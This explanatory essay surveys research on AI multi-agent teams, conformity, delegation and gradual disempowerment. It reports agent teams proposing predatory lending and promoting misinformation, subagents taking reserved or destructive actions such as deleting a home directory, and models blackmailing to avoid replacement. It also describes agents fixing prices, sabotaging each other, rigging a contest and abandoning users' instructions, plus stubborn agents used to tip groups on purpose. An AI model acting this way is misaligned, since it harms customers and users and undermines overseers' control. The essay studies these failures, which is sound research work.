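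Training could supply a substitute. If developers score each copy on its own task, they reward whatever raises that score, including taking resources from other copies. Giving every copy the team's score would reward helping, but that score doesn't show how much each copy contributed. *AGIs as collectives* raises this problem for anyone who wants to give new goals to a group whose members learned their skills individually.

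Selection might also act on groups of AI copies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software that imitates human brains and is easy to copy. The copies would become less alike as they had different experiences, but Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such "superorganisms" might override human values, though they might also help to solve global coordination problems. Something similar could happen with AI agents if companies kept and copied the teams that performed best. Selection among teams would then favour loyalty to the team, whether or not anyone intended it.

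*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, some OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately formed a group, and some put their own tasks at risk for it. In Grinbaum's account, the agents created conventions and commitments by communicating, then treated these as reasons to act. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent's goals come only from its user's prompt. It also has no parallel in the theory of insect colonies, because a worker's relatedness to her sisters is fixed before she hatches, while an agent's aims can apparently change mid-task because of what other agents write to it.

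## How well-behaved agents can form a misbehaving group

A team of AI agents can do things that each member would refuse to do alone. In the discursive dilemma, a voting rule commits a group to a decision that most members oppose, but agents can also go wrong without a vote. They may divide a job so finely that none of them considers its overall effect, or they may follow one another's choices instead of their own judgment. Researchers measured both problems in 2026 and all called their results misalignment, but only the study of divided work compared the agents' conduct with published rules of behaviour. The studies of mutual influence compared groups' choices with their members' preferences.

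### A consultancy and a software team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to teams of agents and to single agents running on the same model (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026). In each task a business goal conflicts with good conduct, and the researchers scored every result on both.

Ten of the tasks went to a consultancy staffed by AI agents. Managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one agent wrote the final proposal. Shen and colleagues modelled the clients' requests on enforcement cases brought by US federal agencies. One client, a bank, wanted 25% more profit from consumer lending within 18 months. It mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who extended their loans or paid late fees. In a similar case in 2011,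 the lender Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle allegations of discrimination.

The other two tasks went to a software team. A project manager divided up the work, coders wrote the parts, and a second coder had to approve each part. One task was to recommend 50 news articles that would get as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views than true ones. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

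Seven AI models from different companies gave each consultancy proposal an ethics score from 1 to 7. They used eight criteria, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, which the researchers adapted from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. A separate score covered business value. For the software, the ethics scores depended on how many recommended articles were false and how many sepsis cases the program missed. Shen and colleagues treat the constitution as a minimum standard and don't claim to measure whether the results are ethical in any broader sense.

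To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told each single agent to imagine a discussion among the consultancy's staff before writing its proposal. They also gave single coders more rounds of work.

### How far the teams fell short

In both settings, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on average than single agents on business value and lower on ethics. Shen and colleagues report that on the bank's request, with scores rescaled to 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

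A single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and suggested transparent fees and financial education instead, but a team of agents proposed looking for customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. When some of the team's agents raised ethical concerns, the team responded by adding a plan to document business reasons for the scheme so that the bank could defend it to regulators.

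Across the ten requests, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the seven-point ethics scale. Part of the difference arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals scored 6.86 on average. Excluding refusals, the difference was 2.27 points. Single agents' proposals averaged 5.75, so the teams' proposals averaged about 3.5. On this scale, a 3 means that a proposal has several ethical shortcomings, and a 6 means that it consistently upholds ethical principles.

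AI graders might prefer cautious language, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters had to judge what each proposal would do if carried out, without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Leaving out the refusals hardly changed the human ratings.

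The human and AI ratings of individual proposals were only moderately correlated (0.57). Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. Even so, the human ratings make it unlikely that wording alone explains the gap.

### What gets lost when agents divide the work

Shen and colleagues looked for explanations in the agents' messages and code. When a manager gives an agent a small part of a job, any limit the manager doesn't write into the assignment tends to get lost. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to search the web or make financial projections just did their tasks. A single agent, which saw the whole request, almost always weighed the ethics explicitly.

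The software teams lost their safeguards in a similar way. On the news task, single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for unverified sources or headlines in capital letters, in 30 of 50 runs. Teams relied on the language model alone in 37 of 50 runs.

One pair of runs had very different ranking formulas. The single agent scored each article by

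engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk),

so an article with a risk of 0.9 lost 63% of its score. The team used

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence,

which put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Of the 50 articles the team recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for the single agent. The team's list also attracted more views, 4.1 million against 2.7 million. Another agent on the team had written documentation that gave reducing misinformation as one of the system's goals.

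The team's formula looks more like a mistake than a choice. It would make sense for a list of suspicious articles for a moderator to check, which may be what the agent that wrote it had in mind. The team could therefore produce a harmful result even if none of its members wanted to spread misinformation. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that poor coordination can cause alignment failures. The cause makes no difference to a user who sees false news, but it matters for predicting whether better models will solve the problem. An agent that gets better at checking how its part fits the whole should make fewer such mistakes.

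### Why objections and reviews failed

Some agents did notice the ethical problems, but their teams worked around these agents. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own assignments ignored emails that raised concerns, then left the objectors out of later emails and kept exchanging material with those still taking part. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore received contributions mostly from agents that had gone along with the request.

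Suppose each of seven agents would refuse a request 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the group refuses depends heavily on how the group treats individual refusals.

| What the group does | Chance that it refuses |
|---|---|
| Stops if any agent refuses | 99.8% |
| Follows the majority | 71% |
| Continues unless every agent refuses | 2.8% |

All three groups have the same members. The consultancy behaved most like the group that continues unless everyone refuses. Copies of one model tend to object to the same requests, so the real differences between the groups would be smaller than in the table. But a group that replaces its objectors' contributions will still refuse less often than one agent working alone.

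Agents also accommodated each other because their training had made them helpful. When one agent proposed an unethical strategy, others added warnings instead of rejecting it, and the final proposal contained both. Single agents given the same request switched to an ethical alternative.

Reviewers did little better. In one run on the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent responsible for the ranking system to approve it. The reviewing agent had written a more balanced system, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers usually ran the existing tests and approved the work if it passed. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make agents less careful, since each can assume that someone else is responsible for the ethics.

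They conclude that simple review doesn't close the gap, because the gap appeared in software teams that already required a second agent's approval. They give no figures for similar teams without reviewers, so the approvals may have helped a little or made things worse. They leave dedicated monitoring agents to future research.

Changing the organisation's structure made little difference either. The researchers tested 90 versions of the consultancy with between 3 and 16 agents, including hierarchies, flat groups and groups with random connections. The share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered much more. Adding even a few of them to an otherwise normal team lowered its ethics score without raising its business score to match.

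When every agent had such instructions, teams were often easier to corrupt than single agents. On the sepsis task, single agents consistently refused to discharge patients when doing so would threaten their lives, even if the instructions allowed it. Teams were more willing to put saving money ahead of patients' welfare. But on the news task, the instructions made single agents behave about as badly as teams.

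### Which models showed less of it

The gap between teams and single agents was much smaller on most tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when it works as an agent. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Treating sepsis | 0.15 | 0.01 |
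| Recommending news | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news task, both single agents and teams improved by 0.21 with the newer model, so the gap between them stayed the same. A model can therefore become better behaved without becoming better at keeping its standards in a team. The averages also don't show that on two of the consultancy tasks, about a car factory and an election campaign, a few Opus 4.5 teams still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores.

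The newer teams avoided most of the ethical decline that came with teamwork, but they also lost most of its business advantage. On the consultancy tasks, that advantage fell from 0.55 with Opus 4.1 to 0.06 with Opus 4.5. This isn't surprising, since the researchers had designed the tasks so that harmful proposals would earn more.

Sonnet 4, another Claude model, showed a large gap like that of Opus 4.1. Two OpenAI models did not, but the reasons are not reassuring. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in teams, so its teams had little room to score lower than single agents. GPT-5 mini agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly, which made their teams less effective than single agents.

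Claude's constitution is also the wrong standard for OpenAI's models. Shen and colleagues therefore built another grader from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Teams did worse by this standard in only some scenarios, such as the bank's request, where the difference was 1.4 points.

The 12 tasks can't show how often teams misbehave in ordinary work, because the researchers chose them to create a conflict between profit and ethics. The researchers claim only that some realistic tasks make a team break rules that a single agent on the same model would follow. The evidence supports this claim well for Opus 4.1. The results may not hold for the several newer models Anthropic has since released, given the difference between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5.

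### The naming game

Agents can also influence one another when they aren't dividing up a job. An experiment called the naming game tests this influence in its simplest form. Two agents, picked at random from a group, each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each then sees what the other chose, and another two agents play. Nobody asks the whole group to agree, but it usually settles on one word eventually.

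In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (August 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues used the game to study how a group's preferences differ from those of its members. The study covered 11 pairs of words and four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. All agents in a group ran on the same model.

Each agent remembered its last five rounds. A round has four possible results, because each of the two agents can choose either word, so the number of possible memories is

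1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365.

The researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word given each possible memory. This let them simulate thousands of agents without running the model for every choice, and they checked that the simulations closely matched games between real agents.

Groups sometimes amplified a preference that their members already had, and sometimes created one that their members didn't have individually. GPT-4o agents with no memory showed no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time. This rose to 72% in groups of ten and 98% in groups of a hundred, and groups of a thousand chose "African" practically every time.

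Groups could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more Llama agents favoured "gay". A researcher who tested one agent, or a group of five, would have predicted the wrong result for a larger group.

A reversal could happen if agents with no memory choose word A 60% of the time, but agents that have seen both words equally often choose word B 60% of the time. In a very small group, one or two early matches can settle the game, so the first choices matter most and A usually wins. In a larger group, most agents meet both words before an early lead can reach everyone, so their response to a mixed record matters more and B wins. An agent's preference when it has no memory doesn't show how it will respond to a mixed record.

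The effects varied a lot between models. Agents on all four models had nearly the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ-32B (Qwen) and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two word pairs, large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree.

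Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a difference between a group's choice and its members' initial preferences. They distinguish this from misalignment with human values and take no position on which word a group ought to choose. A group that reverses an unfair preference would count as misaligned by this definition.

The game is also far from ordinary work. The instructions asked the model to predict what "Player 1" would choose, and the words had no consequences beyond the score. In a richer version, agents gave each other short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed preferences that their members lacked, and these were stronger in larger groups, but the researchers have not fully tested whether reversals also happen in this version.

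### How conformity can trap a group

Agents in the naming game score points for matching each other. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave agents no such reward. They assigned each of 50 agents one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of what all the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and exchanged no arguments. The experiment covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

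Two tendencies explained nearly all the choices. Agents leaned towards the majority, and they leaned towards one opinion regardless of the majority. De Marzo and colleagues found that the chance of an agent choosing its favoured opinion closely follows

½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

Here m is the share of agents that support the favoured opinion minus the share that oppose it, so it runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures how strongly they lean towards the favoured opinion. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, where each atom tends to line up with its neighbours and with any outside magnetic field.

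Take β = 2 and h = 0.2 as an example.

| Agents that support the favoured opinion now | Chance that the next agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 25% | 23% |
| 10% | 8% |

If the group starts evenly divided, the next agent is likely to choose the favoured opinion, so support for it grows. Support still grows slightly from 30%. At 25%, the next agent has a less than 25% chance of choosing the favoured opinion, so support shrinks until only about 6% of agents hold the opinion that they would all lean towards in an evenly divided group. Support can then stay at that level for a very long time.

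A group can get stuck like this only if its agents follow the majority strongly enough and their own leaning is weak enough. Support stops changing when the chance of choosing the favoured opinion equals its current share, which means that

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

The group has a stable position against its own leaning only if this equation has a solution on the unfavoured side. As h increases, that position eventually disappears, at the point where both sides of the equation have the same value and the same slope. The slope of the right side there is β(1 − m²), and the slope of the left side is 1, so m² = 1 − 1/β. Putting this back into the equation gives the strongest leaning at which a group can still get stuck:

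h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If β is 1 or less, no group can stay stuck. The next table expresses the limit as the chance that an agent chooses its favoured opinion when the others are evenly divided.

| Strength of conformity (β) | Agents can get stuck if this chance is below |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 93% |

When β is 3, a group of agents can get stuck on one opinion even if each agent would choose the opposite opinion nine times out of ten in an evenly divided group.

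The experiments fit this theory well. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly divided. When 70% of agents started with "biological sex classification", some groups moved towards the favoured opinion and others moved away from it. When 90% started with it, practically every group stayed with it. But on energy, groups using the same model always returned to "renewable energy", however many agents had started with "fossil fuels".

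The formula predicted that more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap groups of Gemma 3 27B agents, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test this, the researchers randomly chose 20 opinion pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the unfavoured side. The formula correctly predicted which pairs would keep groups stuck and which would let them recover.

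### Tipping a group on purpose

An outsider could use the same effect to change a group's position. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, the theory predicts that 20 stubborn agents could turn a group of 50 against the favoured opinion it had already settled on. The group would keep its new position after the stubborn agents left, because each remaining agent, even with no memory of them, would still see the majority they had helped to create.

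In the experiment, 35 stubborn agents permanently moved a group of 50 Gemma agents to "biological sex classification". On energy, the group returned to its favoured opinion once the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them. For some other pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough. An attacker might need even fewer, since agents respond to the opinions they see. A few agents that post constantly can look like many, and an attacker could show a single agent a list of invented colleagues.

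Larger models usually followed the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family. Tests with groups of 20 to 500 agents suggested that larger groups are at least as easy to trap. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a separate study by De Marzo in which agents chose between two meaningless options. Llama 3 70B agents could reach agreement in groups of up to about 30 and GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest tested.

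De Marzo and colleagues therefore expect the problem to grow as models become more capable. This may be true when agents have only each other's opinions to rely on. When they also have their own evidence, more capable models may be better at resisting a mistaken majority, as Mythos 5 was in Anthropic's hidden-profile tests.

The experiment may also exaggerate how easily agents conform. The models answered immediately, and the researchers turned off or minimized step-by-step reasoning in those that offered it. Agents could not see their own previous opinions and had no facts to weigh against the majority. They followed the majority under all five wordings of the question the researchers tried, but some pairs of opinions could trap a group under one wording and not another.

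De Marzo and colleagues present their results as a warning that groups of AI agents may depart from human values, but they measured whether a group departed from the opinion it would have reached from an even start. The 100 pairs include contested political questions and choices such as pizza or pasta, so a group that favoured pizza but got stuck on pasta would count as misaligned. The study shows convincingly that conformity can override a preference, but not that agents would give up a strong commitment, such as refusing to help with violence, because others had done so. The theory suggests that strong commitments should be the hardest to shift, as the result for renewable energy illustrates.

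### Do harmful choices spread as easily?

Experiments suggest that some models resist harmful ideas. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers put an idea into one agent's instructions and tested whether it would spread to others through messages. Two of the ideas were benign, including one that people should take the welfare of AI systems seriously. Two were harmful, including "AI supremacy", the view that AI systems should dominate people. Agents that adopted AI supremacy stopped doing their assigned work and began to probe the computer system they were running on. But the harmful ideas generally spread less easily. They spread mainly among Gemini agents, while the benign ones spread on both models in the comparison.

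Newer models have also influenced one another in ways that would be illegal for human companies. Anthropic set up markets in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began coordinating prices almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Testing agents one at a time could not have revealed this behaviour, because a single seller has no one to fix prices with.

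The agents in that market had a goal that price-fixing served, so they were not simply conforming. In real incidents, too, it is hard to tell how much conformity contributed. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes OpenAI agents that justified continuing a cyberattack partly by saying that their peers were doing it, but notes that these agents had probably begun to misbehave before they found one another.

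### How the two mechanisms differ

When agents divide a job, they can lose track of the limits on it. An agent that makes financial projections for a predatory loan may never learn who the customers are, and it might well object if it saw the whole plan. A conforming agent, by contrast, is swayed by information it does have. In De Marzo's experiments, each agent knew what every other agent supported, and this knowledge changed its answer.

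The agents could therefore each pass a safety test while the group continued to misbehave. Interviewed alone, an agent from the divided team might have nothing wrong to report, because its own part of the work looked harmless. An agent from the conforming group would return to its usual answer once it could no longer see the majority's opinion.

Group size also matters, but its effect varies between experiments. Shen and colleagues tested software teams of two, four and eight agents on Opus 4.1. Single agents had ethics scores of about 0.95 and the teams scored between about 0.75 and 0.85, so dividing the work between two agents was enough to lower the score. Size has a less predictable effect in the naming game. A preference that holds in a group of five can reverse in a group of six, and some results become certain only with thousands of agents. A small trial could therefore reveal that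 a team acts less ethically when it divides a job, but it could easily miss preferences that the same agents would converge on at full scale.

Both mechanisms can operate in the same team. In the consultancy, most agents saw only their own part of the job, and the few that recognised the ethical problem were outnumbered. The other agents could finish the proposal without the objectors' help or agreement.

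Agents can even cause harm together without dividing up a job or influencing each other. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent tried to get its own jobs accepted by sending up to 30 requests a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. One agent doing this might have caused little trouble, but the agents were so alike that they all chose the same tactic.

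## Who directs a collective of AI agents

A person who uses a team of AI agents usually gives instructions to only one of them, the coordinator. The coordinator splits the request into assignments for the other agents and turns their results into a report. Most of the agents therefore work from messages that the person didn't write and may not see.

The meaning of a request can change at several points. Whoever builds the system decides which roles exist and which tools each agent can use. The coordinator decides what to pass on, each worker interprets its assignment according to its own role, and the agent that writes the report decides what to tell the person.

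### How instructions lose their limits

In experiments, losses of the principal's intent do not build up steadily along a chain of handoffs. They would if every handoff were equally likely to lose part of that intent, as in the earlier example of messages relayed by coordinators. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates steady buildup with a 3% loss at each handoff, which compounds to 26% after ten.

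*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 ordinary office tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare. In each task, the user asked for some work and reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, the agents had to check payments to suppliers and prepare a batch of them, but issue nothing until the user agreed. Nobody tried to trick the agents, but they had the tools for the reserved actions, so they could overstep simply by finishing the job. The table gives averages for five models.

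| Arrangement | Completed all the required work | Took a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85% | 0.4% |
| Network of equals | 86% | 0.7% |
| Hierarchy with coordinators | 97% | 11.7% |

Hierarchies got more done than networks of equals, but they took reserved actions far more often. They did so in 2.7% of tasks with one level of coordinators and in 19.8% with three. The number of agents wasn't the cause, since enlarging a network from two agents to eight made almost no difference. Every worker in a hierarchy depends on a coordinator's version of the request, while in a network the agent that receives the request can act on it directly.

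Agents usually passed on the goal but often dropped the user's limits. More than 70% of these losses happened at the first handoff, however deep the hierarchy was. If three handoffs each had a 3% chance of losing the limit, only about 34% of the losses would happen at the first. Deeper hierarchies mainly added agents that could act on an order already missing its limits.

Operators can save money by putting a strong model in charge of cheaper ones, but these mixed hierarchies took forbidden actions more often than hierarchies of either model alone. The rate of forbidden actions averaged 1.0% in hierarchies made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, 9.4% in those made up of the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, and 24.9% in those where Sol led Nano workers. Sol's teams weakened or dropped the user's limit in about 45% of runs, but Sol workers rarely took the forbidden action anyway. Nano workers took it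 more often, so testing Sol alone would not have revealed the problem.

Xu and colleagues connect these results to an incident in July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's Codex, running on Sol, to clean up one project folder, and a subordinate agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the user's files, which the request had not authorised. In the experiments, checking each action against the user's original words, instead of the coordinator's version of them, reduced the number of reserved actions with every model.

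A coordinator can also direct others badly because it doesn't know enough. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found that delegating questions did not consistently improve accuracy. On questions about events after the coordinator's training data ended, delegating could lower accuracy substantially, while the same model did much better when it used the tools itself.

### What the principal hears back

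*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for cases where an agent puts its own role's objective above the overall goal. An agent whose role is to find evidence might keep searching long after the team has enough to answer the question. Goal drift can also distort what a team reports to its principal.

The essay *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated company in which five agents ran operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance. A medical client suffered an outage, partly because of a decision to hold back an approval. The finance agent blamed the outage on "release timing" and didn't mention the decision. The engineering agent then wrote about the order of releases, and the operations agent changed the job's status to monitoring. The client's compensation clock ended up stopped in the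 billing system, although the outage had lasted long enough to require a credit and a review.

In the fifth round, all five agents received evidence that settled what had happened, but they wrote five more updates without correcting anything. A single agent that went through the same events kept the record accurate. This simulation was run after several other scenarios in which the teams stayed honest or a shared memo kept everyone consistent, so it shows that a team can mislead its principal without any member setting out to lie, but not how often this happens.

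### The principal-agent problem

Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for the difficulty of getting someone to act on your behalf when they know things you don't and may want something different. The agency loss is the gap between what you, the principal, wanted and what you get. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that the theory also applies to AI teams, whether the principal is a person or a coordinating agent.

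The problem takes two forms, which economists call moral hazard and adverse selection. In moral hazard, the principal can't see what the agent does, as when an employee slacks off while the manager is away. In adverse selection, the principal can't see what the agent is like or what it knows, as when a dealer sells a car with a hidden fault.

Rauba and colleagues illustrate the first with a gold miner whose employer can't observe effort. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work makes a good find two-thirds likely, and slacking makes it one-third likely. A miner on a fixed wage gains nothing from effort, so the employer expects

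⅓ × 2,000 + ⅔ × 500 = $1,000

before wages. In their example, a bonus of $100 for a good find is just enough to make hard work worthwhile. The employer then expects

⅔ × (2,000 − 100) + ⅓ × 500 = $1,433.

The employer still can't see the miner working, but no longer needs to.

The bonus works because the miner wants money and dislikes effort. An AI agent has no wages to spend and doesn't get tired, so neither motive applies directly, but it could still have something to gain. Rauba and colleagues cite simulated tests in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when there was no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. An agent may also skip work, for example by running only the easy checks and reporting that everything passed, if its training rewarded convincing reports more than careful work.

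Hidden effort should be easier to detect in AI agents than in human staff, because an operator can record every message the agents send and every command they run. Rauba and colleagues argue that somebody still has to read the records. A coordinator can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent's written reasoning doesn't always match what led to its answer. A principal who checked every step would also lose most of the benefit of delegating.

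The theory fits agents with conflicting goals better than it fits the failures that Xu and colleagues measured, in which the agents had no apparent reason to defy the user. Incentives can't make an agent respect a limit it doesn't know about, so clearer communication would help more. Incentives will matter more if agents develop lasting goals of their own.

### One owner and a million copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI. In his example, Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could review every change to the company's code, answer every customer and handle every negotiation. A central AI, "mega-Sundar", would learn from everything the copies saw, and Google might spend $100 billion a year running it. Patel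 is 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

Patel thinks the principal-agent problem would disappear inside the company because every employee would work only for its profits. The evidence so far doesn't support this. The hierarchies that averaged 11.7% in Xu and colleagues' tests used one model for all their agents, and they still exceeded the user's instructions. Patel assumes much better communication than today's agents have, with copies exchanging their internal representations directly instead of writing to each other. That might preserve the user's limits, but the copies would also need to share an aim, and identical weights don't guarantee that they would.

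Patel expects the problem to get worse between the AI that runs the company and its shareholders. The AI would know everything about the business, but the shareholders would know no more than they do now. They could see the profits but might have no idea how the company made them.

If the owner does keep control, the company could serve them well and everyone else badly, because it would no longer need employees who can refuse. In a company staffed by people, an owner who wants to cheat customers needs employees to write the contracts, change the software and answer the complaints. Any of them might object, resign or talk to a journalist. If a scheme needs 20 people, and each has an independent 10% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one model all respond in the same way, and that model has a 10% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance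 that none of them does is 90%.

Copies that always agree could also make refusal more effective, because the owner can't replace a reluctant copy with a willing one. But an owner who can choose or retrain the model can look for one that complies, and an owner that develops its own models has even more freedom. Dividing the work among agents can weaken refusal further. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that some models carried out harmful requests more often as subordinates than when working alone.

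Other checks would remain, since customers could leave, regulators could investigate, and courts could impose fines. Patel relies mainly on profit and loss, which show whether a company's plans work in practice. Like Wei Dai, he expects automated firms to grow much larger than today's, but he thinks a firm that grew too large could lose touch with the market. Profit is a poor check on harm to outsiders, though, because a company can pollute a river or overcharge people who have no alternative and stay profitable for years.

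### Several owners with conflicting orders

Agents that serve different principals can come into conflict because each follows its orders. Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model access to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about one another at first, and they couldn't all succeed. Anthropic ran this four-hour test 120 times with each model.

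All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out, or the agents never reached a settlement. In some runs, all but one of the agents gave up.

The agents that made peace had usually realised that the others were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. Many apologised in writing, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to step in. Some Mythos 5 agents reached a truce only after one of them had shut the others out and then let them back in, so the 98% doesn't mean they behaved well throughout.

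Agents can also agree to a truce without consulting their principals. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. When it won, the others accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This was more sensible than fighting for four hours, but the users might have preferred to decide for themselves.

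Agents that cooperate well can cause a different problem, such as keeping prices high. The sellers in Anthropic's simulated markets, described in the previous section, did this even without a private channel. One of them had earlier argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Sellers don't need an agreement to keep prices high, because undercutting can earn them less over time. Suppose three sellers with the same costs charge the same price and share a total profit of $400 a round, or about $133 each. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny could take nearly the whole $400 for one round. If the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, it earns nothing after that. Matching prices therefore earns more in total if the market lasts more than three rounds and nobody knows which round will be the last.

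With n sellers, each gets 1/n of the profit, and matching the others' price earns more than undercutting them after about n rounds. Eight sellers therefore need more patience than three, but AI agents that play many rounds can easily have enough. Public prices are all they need to notice an undercut and respond to it.

The conflict in the rewriting experiment wasted the principals' time and damaged their work. The agents in the market served their principals well, but customers would have borne the cost. Training agents to get along would help with the conflict but could make the harm to customers worse.

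### When nobody directs the whole

An economy may contain thousands of AI collectives with different owners and nobody in charge of them all. Competition then influences which ways of working spread. Suppose an industry is evenly divided between firms where people review important AI decisions and firms where they don't. If the reviews limit growth to 2% a year while the other firms grow at 10%, the share held by firms with reviews falls from 50% to 18% in 20 years and to less than 5% in 40. This happens without any firm changing its policy, even though every owner might have preferred that all firms keep the reviews.

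Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that pressures like this could lead humanity to lose its influence over its own future, even if no AI system seeks power and nothing dramatic happens. They called this process gradual disempowerment. Their argument starts from the fact that economies, cultures and governments have always needed people to run them, which has helped keep these institutions useful to people.

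AI could remove the need for people in the economy, culture and government. If machines do nearly all the work, people lose their wages and then their part in economic decisions. AI systems could also produce most of what people read and watch. In the past, an ideology that made its followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with them, but AI could sustain such an ideology. Governments that no longer depend on citizens' labour would have less reason to listen to them. Each change could speed up the others, for example if people who lost economic influence then lost political influence too.

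Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people who lose their wages can still have wealth, because they will still own companies, land and computer chips. If AI systems are aligned, they can invest on their owners' behalf, and governments can tax any income the systems themselves earn. He accepts that ownership could become very concentrated, since many people own little. But he sees no reason why the few dozen people who lead the main governments and AI companies would also lose control. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to reach an agreement.

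Davidson therefore expects the main danger to come from either misaligned AI or a small human elite. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe. He adds that a gradual process gives people time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good.

Defenders of the argument reply that legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Similarly, AI systems that run a ministry or a company might serve the institution instead of the person nominally in charge. Property also depends on a state that is willing to enforce it, and people who can't earn wages would have no other income if the state stopped enforcing it. But the British example also helps the critics,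 because the monarchy's loss of power involved a civil war and the execution of Charles I.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) adds a formal argument about why institutions might fail. Growth would make people cheap to support, but an AI that doesn't care about people gains nothing by supporting them. Institutions can protect people only while

(the AI's dependence on people) + (its cost of conflict) > (the share people need).

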